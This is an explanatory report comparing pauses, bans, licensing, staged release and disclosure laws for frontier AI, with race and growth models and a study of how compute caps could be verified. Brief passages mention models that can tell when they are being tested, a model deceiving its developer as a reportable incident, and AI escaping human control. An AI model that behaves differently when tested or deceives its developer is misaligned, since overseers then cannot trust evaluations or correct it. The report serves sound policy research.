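# Pausing Frontier AI, Releasing It in Stages or Regulating It by Law: The Evidence and the Politics

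## What a pause, a ban, a licence, staged release and a disclosure law each do

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A single current model can write software, answer expert-level science questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few companies can afford to build one. The skills that make these models useful also help people who want to break into computer networks or make weapons, and many researchers worry that later models will escape human control. The three main responses open to governments and companies are to stop development, require permission for it, or let it continue with limited release and compulsory disclosure.

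In practice the three approaches take five forms: a pause, a ban, a licence, staged release and a disclosure law. People who want to "slow AI down" may mean any of them. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies agreed that development should slow. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed measures ranging from office badges and laptops for outside evaluators to an international "speed limit" on models that improve themselves. Giving evaluators access would not itself stop any development, but a speed limit would bind every company in every country that signed.

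### From training data to public release

Developers build a frontier model in steps, and each policy applies at a different one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, divides the work into six stages. Developers first gather and clean data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with tests until it performs as they want. They then combine it with filters, web access and other tools, deploy the resulting system, and continue to monitor and update it.

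Pre-training is the easiest stage for a regulator to see because it needs so many chips. Many proposals therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so a rule that applies before training has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. A rule that applies before release can use test results, though these do not reliably predict risk in the real world either. Since early 2025, a growing share of the gains in capability has come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a threshold that counted only pre-training would miss more and more of them. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards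 the total, but not the computation that users consume afterwards.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model before, or without, releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that employees sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to read the company's code, alter experimental code and launch training runs. Customers, journalists and competitors notice when a public product misbehaves, but they cannot observe a model used only inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. If that use leads to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and train more capable successors with little or no human involvement, a rule that applies only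 from public release will take effect too late to govern it.

### The five options

A pause temporarily halts the training of frontier models, or another stage of their development, until a stated or implied condition is met. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end, usually on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most domains. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would write such a ban into law.

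The difference between a pause and a ban is smaller than the words suggest, because a ban can also include conditions for lifting it. The best-known text for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates to October of that year. It calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. It still counts as a ban in this report because nobody can say when scientists will reach that consensus, and no institution is responsible for declaring it.

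Under licensing, which lawyers also call approval regulation, a developer needs official approval before it trains, uses or releases a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes three points at which a developer might need approval: before it starts training a model, before it releases the model's weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone with a copy run the model), and before it opens access through its own servers.

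Staged release means giving a model first to a few vetted users and widening access as tests and safeguards allow. It works only while the developer keeps the weights private, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. A disclosure law makes developers publish safety plans, test results or incidents but does not require prior approval. A data-centre moratorium, which halts the building of computing facilities, is separate from these five measures because it restricts infrastructure.

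| Option | What it stops | What triggers it | Who decides | Whom it binds | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training, or any work that makes frontier models more capable | A date, a compute threshold or a dangerous test result | One company for itself, or governments for all | That company, or every developer under those governments | A date, or proof that a stated condition holds |
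| Ban | Development of superintelligence, as the text defines it | Entry into force of a law or treaty | Legislatures and treaty parties | Every developer in the countries concerned | No planned end: repeal, or a very demanding condition |
| Licence | Training, use or release without approval | A plan to train or release a model above a threshold | A regulator | Developers above the threshold | Approval, model by model; the duty to apply remains |
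| Staged release | Wide access | The developer's own test results | The developer | The developer and the users it admits | Safeguards that justify wider access |
| Disclosure law | Nothing directly | A release, an incident or a reporting date | Legislators fix the duty; the developer still decides on release | Developers above a threshold | No planned end; the duty recurs |

### One dangerous model under each regime

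Suppose a company has used more than 10^26 operations to train a new model. During post-training, its testers find that the model can break into well-defended corporate networks without human help. Something similar happened in 2026, when OpenAI found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, as Rodriguez (2026) recounts in an explainer on ways to slow AI.

The effect of a pause here depends on its wording. A halt to training above the threshold would stop the rest of the post-training, but would not by itself stop the company from selling the model as it stands. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a stricter option, a mandatory pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers. The company could then no longer use its hacking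 model to build a better one, but the rule on computing power would not stop criminals from becoming customers.

A pause with a capability trigger fits the case better. The company would have to show that it can keep the model under control before making it more powerful. Rodriguez likes this logic because the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem does, but points to two weaknesses. Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, which makes their safety hard to prove, and by the time a model triggers the pause, it already exists and could be stolen.

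A ban on superintelligence would probably not cover the model. The Future of Life Institute's statement concerns systems that outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and skill at hacking alone does not meet that definition. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out what a wider prohibition, a lasting global moratorium, would need: coverage of all dangerous AI activities, a clear list of what states permit and prohibit, controls on advanced chips, and an agreed response to violations. Under such an agreement, the training run would presumably never have begun, and nobody would have learned that the model could hack.

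Under a licensing regime, the company would have needed the regulator's approval twice, first to train the model and then to deploy it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a procedure adapted from the one the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify new types of aircraft. Before training, the firm applies for a Training Authorization, submitting a timetable, estimates of how capabilities will progress, and proof of security measures. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the firm plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The regulator would add the discovery about hacking to that list. If the experiments fail, the firm may not release the model; if they succeed, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets the conditions of use. The first difficulty the proposal lists is that firms may deploy without permission, for instance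 internally, which is where our company would be most tempted to do so.

In a staged release, the company makes all these decisions itself. It might first offer the model to firms that defend networks, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. It could then open the model to others once filters catch most malicious requests. Training and internal use continue in the meantime. A competitor with an equally capable model doesn't have to stage its release.

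The disclosure law, SB 53, lets the company continue training and release the model. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must have published a framework for managing catastrophic risk. That risk includes autonomous cyberattacks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the day of release. Until then, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The discovery alone would not trigger the 15-day deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident". Such an incident requires either actual harm or a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

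SB 53 does require the company to comply with its own framework, so if it has promised not to release a model with such skills, releasing one breaks the law. But the company may change that promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

The most famous request for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with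 outside audits. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for was narrower than its reputation suggests. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that research in general would have continued, as would the use of systems already on the market. It suggests a compute threshold as one way to define "more powerful than GPT-4", and concedes that the coordination the organisers hoped for would take longer than six months.

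No laboratory complied with the letter. Six months later, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the work was "still charging ahead", though it credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. On the letter's first anniversary, its organiser, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Many people who shared the fears expressed in the letter had doubted the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, records that the debate's organisers could find nobody to defend the plain six-month version. Most participants thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If they were right, a six-month pause would barely have slowed the laboratories, yet none would commit to one that outsiders could check.

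### How the options turn into one another

Besides the pause, the letter called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and a certification system. Aguirre later told Axios that China's approval process for chatbots, a form of licensing, proves governments can slow the release of AI.

A pause can give governments time to set up licensing. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim proposed a monitoring agency similar to the US drug regulator that would approve small models with little review and examine frontier models closely. Governments could halt frontier training just until the agency was ready. The AI Futures Project likewise intends its mandatory pause to last only until the rules that let training resume are in place.

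A licence requirement can also amount to a pause if the regulator approves nothing. Astral Codex Ten's example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Utilities finished many reactors in the 1980s that they had begun earlier, so Astral Codex Ten overstates the case when it says the commission's approvals process kept anyone from building a nuclear plant between 1975 and 2023. Aguirre blames the industry's collapse on the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, which he attributes largely to poor training and safety standards. Whichever cause mattered more, very little was built for decades even though the rules formally permitted construction. Matthew Barnett warned that moratoria can also become permanent after governments announce them as temporary.

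Disclosure requirements can gradually become licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they must submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually they may need approval before they start. Illinois has gone slightly beyond disclosure with a July 2026 law that requires outside audits, starting in 2028, of whether developers follow their own safety plans, according to Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026).

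Some proposals would slow development without halting it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* rejects six-month training pauses because of their significant downsides and recommends a cap on the computing power that companies use for internal research. Such a cap is a partial pause, and a regulator could loosen or tighten it as evidence came in.

### Five tests of what is preferable

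People who agree on all of the above can still rank the options differently because they care about different results. Five tests cover most of their disagreements.

An obvious test of each option is whether it reduces catastrophic risk overall, including the risk from developers it does not cover. If only careful companies pause, the risk from their models may fall, but a less careful developer may take the lead.

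The drawback is losing the benefits of later models that arrive late or never. Every option in the table would allow today's models to stay in use, and Rodriguez argues that these alone could transform science and medicine. The lost benefits can include safety. The Astral Codex Ten blogger put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance of ruin or steep decline within a century without AI at over 50 per cent. These are one person's guesses, but they show why somebody who takes extinction seriously might still want a short pause and oppose a long one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also counts delay as a harm, both to people now alive and to civilisation's long-term security, and still finds a strong case for at least "building the brakes". In its view, the hard questions are about what restraint would look like in practice.

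A rule must therefore also be feasible, which means someone must be able to adopt it, detect breaches and act on them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that different groups currently hold the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can examine them and warn of problems, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

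Resistance to abuse matters because an effective rule can still serve the wrong people. Large companies could use an expensive licence to keep out small rivals, and a government that controls who may train models holds a new kind of power. In the 2023 debate, Quintin Pope considered concentrated power the biggest threat from AI and opposed regulation that would entrust AI to a few supposedly safer corporations. Looser rules are open to abuse by developers. SB 53, for example, lets each developer define the thresholds by which it judges its own models.

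Democratic legitimacy concerns who makes the decision and whether the public accepts it. The 2023 letter says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and the later statement on superintelligence makes public support a condition for lifting the ban. Staged release is weak by this standard, even when a company handles it well, because the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in the decision. A statute has a better claim to legitimacy, provided legislators understood what they were voting for.

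## Theory: when waiting reduces risk and when it adds to it

A halt gives safety researchers more time, but it gives the same time to any rival who ignores it. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of races, learning and delay to work out which effect is larger. The models give opposite results, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about rivals and about what people learn while they wait.

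### Why rivals cut safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. The model assigns each team a fixed skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

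A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety precautions is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Its rivals face the same choice, and each team keeps cutting until the better chance of winning no longer outweighs the added danger. The race is then at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and µ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If that figure exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which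 rises with more teams or more enmity and falls as skill matters more.

The percentages below come from putting µ = 1.5 into the paper's formulas. They illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate any real risk.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
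| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Extra rivals increase the risk in almost every version of the model. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race.

Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that information about teams' capabilities adds to the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. This counts against publishing test results, which disclosure laws sometimes require, because competitors can learn from them how close the race is. However, Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust rivals need to agree on anything safer. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and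 the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. Secrecy may therefore reduce gambling among teams that cannot cooperate, but it may also wreck an agreement where cooperation is possible.

The race model also shows when one company can slow down alone without losing the race. If everyone knows every team's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A company with a large lead can use it to take precautions, but if it gives up more than its lead, a rival wins and the risk depends on that rival's precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those who abandon safety may arrive first, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on human-level AI in 37 countries, several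 of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects presumably could not afford to train a frontier model today, so the number of serious rivals is much smaller.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that losing ground makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, which the 2013 model leaves out because its teams choose only once. If companies behave the same way, a visible halt by one might lead the others to show some restraint. But a laboratory game is weak evidence about firms with billions of dollars at stake.

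### What people learn by waiting

Nobody in the race model learns anything as time passes, so delay has no value of its own. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) includes such learning in its model of an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming.

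A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the current chance that disaster strikes, multiplied by the chance that the sector could not switch back, and then by the damage plus the lost output that would follow. In the paper's example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20 per cent to about 8, and 40 years reduce it to about 3. Half the sectors would be unable to switch back, and the damage in each ranges from one to five times its output.

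With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent, and almost 60 years if the new one improves at 3.8 per cent. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the harm it can do grows with its power, and because starting late does little to reduce benefits that compound quickly. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

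The argument for waiting depends on adoption being hard to undo. If every sector could switch back immediately, society could try the technology and drop it when trouble appeared. The argument also depends on people being able to learn about the technology's harms without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that warnings arrive at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. If people discover AI's harms mainly by using AI, a halt stops the learning that was supposed to justify it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach something, and suggest that a few sectors could experiment first.

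Their model is about when to adopt a technology that keeps improving while society waits, so it supports staged release and limits on particular uses better than a halt to training. In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. A regulator that cannot set the ideal tax for each sector can still improve the outcome by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

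### Growth against catastrophe

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) ignores learning and asks how much extinction risk faster growth is worth. His rule is to keep using advanced AI as long as δ × v is no greater than g. Here g is the growth that another year of AI brings, δ is the chance that the year ends in human extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000.

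Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the cost is 6 per cent of consumption and society should continue. If the risk is 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent and society should stop immediately. Jones warns readers that both risk figures are "completely made up", which matters because nobody can measure the difference between them, and that difference determines whether society should continue or stop.

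How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. Since v rises with wealth, the rule implies that they should eventually stop. If the value of extra money falls slowly (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years in the 1 per cent case. Consumption then grows 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value falls faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4 per cent.

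Longer lives change this result more than higher incomes do. In Jones's second model, society takes on all the risk at once when it adopts AI. With a coefficient of 2, the highest risk worth taking is 4.9 per cent if AI only speeds up growth, and 29 per cent if it also halves the death rate. The difference is so large because people value extra wealth less as they get richer, while extra years of life directly offset the risk of dying.

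Jones's model leaves out safety work that would lower the risk during a delay, and Jones concedes that waiting for such work might be best. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden added a note saying that an error in his code had affected the table of optimal pauses, and that the corrected code recommended a pause for some settings.

Jones also treats a world without advanced AI as free of extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reject that assumption. If any dangerous technology already exists, halting progress also carries risk. Suppose, for illustration, that existing weapons have a 0.2 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, and that society needs a certain amount of progress to remove the danger. The total risk is about 10 per cent if that progress takes 50 years and about 5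 per cent if it takes 25. Growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more for safety.

These benefits depend on which technologies speed up. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies advance faster together, and note that it can still raise the risk if policy is bad enough. An AI pause would slow AI but not other technologies, such as vaccines and reactors, except where they rely on AI. The model therefore doesn't show that such a pause would be harmful.

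Greater wealth may not make the world safer either. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, objected that states, however rich, build dangerous technology because they fear conquest. States racing each other might therefore spend new wealth on weapons, even if a planner who controlled the whole world might spend it on safety.

### When a year's delay pays

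Put simply, in these models a year's delay is worthwhile if the expected loss it avoids is greater than the benefits it postpones plus the risk added by rivals who continue.

In this illustrative example, one unit is the benefit of having a more capable generation of AI for one year, and a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units. Launching now carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A year of safety work would cut that to 8 per cent, reducing the expected loss by 2 units. Waiting that year gives up 1 unit of benefit, and rivals who keep going add half a percentage point of risk, or 0.5 units of expected loss. Waiting is therefore better by 0.5 units.

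| What changes | Expected loss avoided | Benefits forgone | Risk added by rivals | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safety work cuts the risk only to 9% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Rivals add 1.5 points of risk | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| A year of benefits is worth twice as much | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| A catastrophe costs 50 units | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | No |
| Every rival joins the halt | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

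Even someone who cares only about survival needs to know whether a delay raises or lowers total risk. If safety work during a year's delay removes 2 percentage points of risk but rivals add 3, total risk rises, and a worse catastrophe only strengthens the case against delay. The 2-point reduction also assumes that researchers use the year for safety work. It may not happen if the rule that imposes the delay also stops them from running the models they need to study.

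### What builds up during a halt

Chips and algorithms can both improve during a pause in frontier training, which builds up unused capacity called an overhang. Suppose governments forbid new frontier training runs for a few years but don't restrict chipmakers or researchers. By the end, companies own three times as much computing power, and algorithms are twice as efficient. The gains multiply, so the first training run after the pause can use six times as much effective computation as the last one before it.

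After a halt, the whole sixfold gain may arrive in one jump. Without the halt, developers would probably have reached the same level over those years through several generations of models, and people could have studied each one before the next arrived.

The size of the jump depends on what else stops. These figures keep the assumptions of the example:

| What the halt covers | Chips | Algorithms | Usable computation at the end |
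|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 3× | 2× | 6× |
| Training and chip production | 1× | 2× | 2× |
| Training and algorithm research | 3× | 1× | 3× |
| All of them | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Even the last row is a little optimistic, because engineers could keep designing chips while factories were closed, and production might leap ahead when they reopened.

The main reply to the overhang argument is that chips and algorithms do not improve by themselves. Researchers often need large experiments to learn which methods work at scale, and a pause would prevent many of those experiments. Companies also buy chips because they expect to train and sell more powerful models. If a halt on training reduced the gain from chips to a factor of 2 and the gain from algorithms to a factor of 1.3, usable computation would grow by a factor of 2.6 instead of 6.

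Much would depend on the rule's threshold. If it allowed small experiments, plenty of useful research could continue. Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs, provided they could measure how large the runs were.

### Early, late and partial pauses

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should be launched if only the interests of people now alive count. These people have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everybody's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would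 be 33 per cent.

The answer changes a good deal once waiting is possible. In each year of delay, about 2.5 per cent of people die of ordinary causes, while safety work makes the launch less dangerous. Rearranging Bostrom's basic formula shows that it is best to wait until the risk of launching falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch and r is the rate at which the risk declines.

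If the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the best wait under the formula is about nine years. If safety work removes nine-tenths a year, the best wait is less than two years, because little risk soon remains. If it removes only a hundredth, the best choice is to launch at once, because too many people would die during a wait that barely reduced the risk. Even after the nine-year wait, the launch would carry a risk of about 19 per cent, which many readers will take as a reason to doubt the moral assumptions behind the formula.

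Bostrom's fuller model separates the time it takes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks, from any pause before its full deployment. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they can study AGI itself, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and slower gains afterwards. A pause at that point would therefore achieve more than an equally long pause years earlier. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI quickly and then slow down before deploying it fully.

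Pausing too early is also politically risky. If nothing dangerous appears, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when they need it. But waiting until danger is near has the same weaknesses as any pause triggered by a model's capabilities. Tests may give misleading results, and developers must keep control of a dangerous model that already exists.

Competition is likely to be fiercest just when a pause would be most useful. Bostrom estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead at most, which leaves little time for precautions. Coordinating a pause can take longer than the pause itself, as the organisers of the 2023 letter admitted, so governments that want to pause at a late stage would have to start preparing before then.

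A fixed end date for a pause is hard to defend. Bostrom models a series of safety tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. The tests seldom distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but they catch systems that are clearly very dangerous. They help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

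Some people who would welcome a complete pause worry about partial ones. Holden Karnofsky, a long-time funder of AI safety research, has argued that halting only large training runs could let chips and algorithms accumulate and make later progress faster. His objection is strongest in the sixfold case above and weakest where the halt also slows research. Bostrom adds that a pause in some countries could move work to less careful ones, and that an exemption for national security could push it into military programmes. He finds a pause more attractive when a leading company uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, needs no new enforcement body and is in less danger of becoming permanent.

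Several of the dangers on Bostrom's list, such as cheating and relocation, apply to pauses that fail and are weak objections to a global pause that holds. But nobody can guarantee in advance that a pause will hold, so its supporters need to estimate how likely it is to fail and whether a failed attempt would leave the world worse off than no attempt.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has angered people who want development to slow. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads it as an argument for acceleration and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter predicted that people would quote its surgery metaphor and slogan to support going faster, despite its caveats. A reply defended the exercise as a way to examine one part of a complicated ethical question at a time. Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis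 does not imply any particular policy, and the preface to the forum version advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

The critics' best point is that the argument counts only people alive now, while extinction would also prevent every future life. Bostrom notes his earlier finding that very long delays can be worthwhile if those lives count. The simplest model also gives an odd result even if only living people matter. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk of doom to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people would then be worthwhile, because the survivors' extra centuries would raise the average lifespan. His later models give less weight to very long lives, which softens this result, but few voters would accept the simple version as a guide to policy.

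### What the models cannot show

We cannot tell from these models whether governments should pause AI now, because the most important inputs are in dispute. Bostrom's tables cover starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calls any numerical estimate of the best risk to accept "very speculative", though he was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could look like a rational gamble. Both Bostrom's formula and the worked example also depend on how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, for which there is no agreed measure.

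More data would not remove every disagreement. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns while it waits, and Jones assumes that it doesn't. In most of the growth models, one planner controls the world, while in the race models nobody does. A pause agreed by two governments and a handful of companies would fall between the two.

The models are more useful for showing when beliefs are inconsistent. In Bostrom's basic model, someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and safety research is making no progress has no reason to ask for a pause of a few years, because the risk would be the same when the pause ended. They should want an immediate launch if the risk is below 97 per cent and a permanent ban if it is above that.

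## Engineering studies: could a pause be verified and enforced?

Rivals are unlikely to keep to a pause unless they can check on each other. Most plans for checking focus on chips, because people can copy software and hide ideas, but very few companies can make the chips that frontier training requires. Several research groups have worked out how governments could find these chips, learn what their owners use them for and stop forbidden work.

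### A draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present the fullest draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They consider a worldwide halt the only acceptable response to the danger of superintelligence. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from advancing towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing models.

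The agreement starts by limiting the computation used to train models. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a hundred times lower than the threshold in SB 53. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so its developer could keep running it but couldn't train another on the same scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

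Next, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Owners would report them, and police and intelligence agencies would look for the rest through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data centre. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can start at the factory. Scher and colleagues want to find the old ones too, because the number of unmonitored chips matters even if they are a tiny share of the world's stock. They also expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips.

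Inspectors inside the data centres would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). At first, they would need continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later reduce the number of inspections, but engineers still have to develop them.

The coalition would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only methods on an approved list, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research. Self-driving cars and other specialised applications would be exempt.

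The coalition would first use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against a state that broke the rules or refused to join. Countries could then disrupt a project using "other means at their disposal", which presumably include sabotage or force.

Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. They therefore propose adopting it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions as political support grows, which is how arms control has usually developed. Some early steps need little new technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its existing export controls. Officials or auditors would check whether chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone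 is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. The same checks could later help monitor a treaty.

Other researchers think governments could start with human inspectors instead of devices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This needs no new technology, but it covers only the laboratories that inspectors know about, and companies would have to reveal their secrets to a rival state.

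### How a fixed cap loosens

A compute cap limits the number of operations in a training run, but the danger comes from what the finished model can do. Every year researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year.

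The table shows what happens if governments fix the cap at 10^24 operations and algorithms keep improving, using the rates at both ends of that range and an illustrative rate in between.

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Time until a legal run matches a 10^26 run of today | Cap needed after two years to hold capability steady | Time until the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip |
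|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 10^22 | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10^20 | 8 months |

Even at the slowest rate, an unrevised cap would permit a hundred times as much effective training after just over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress.

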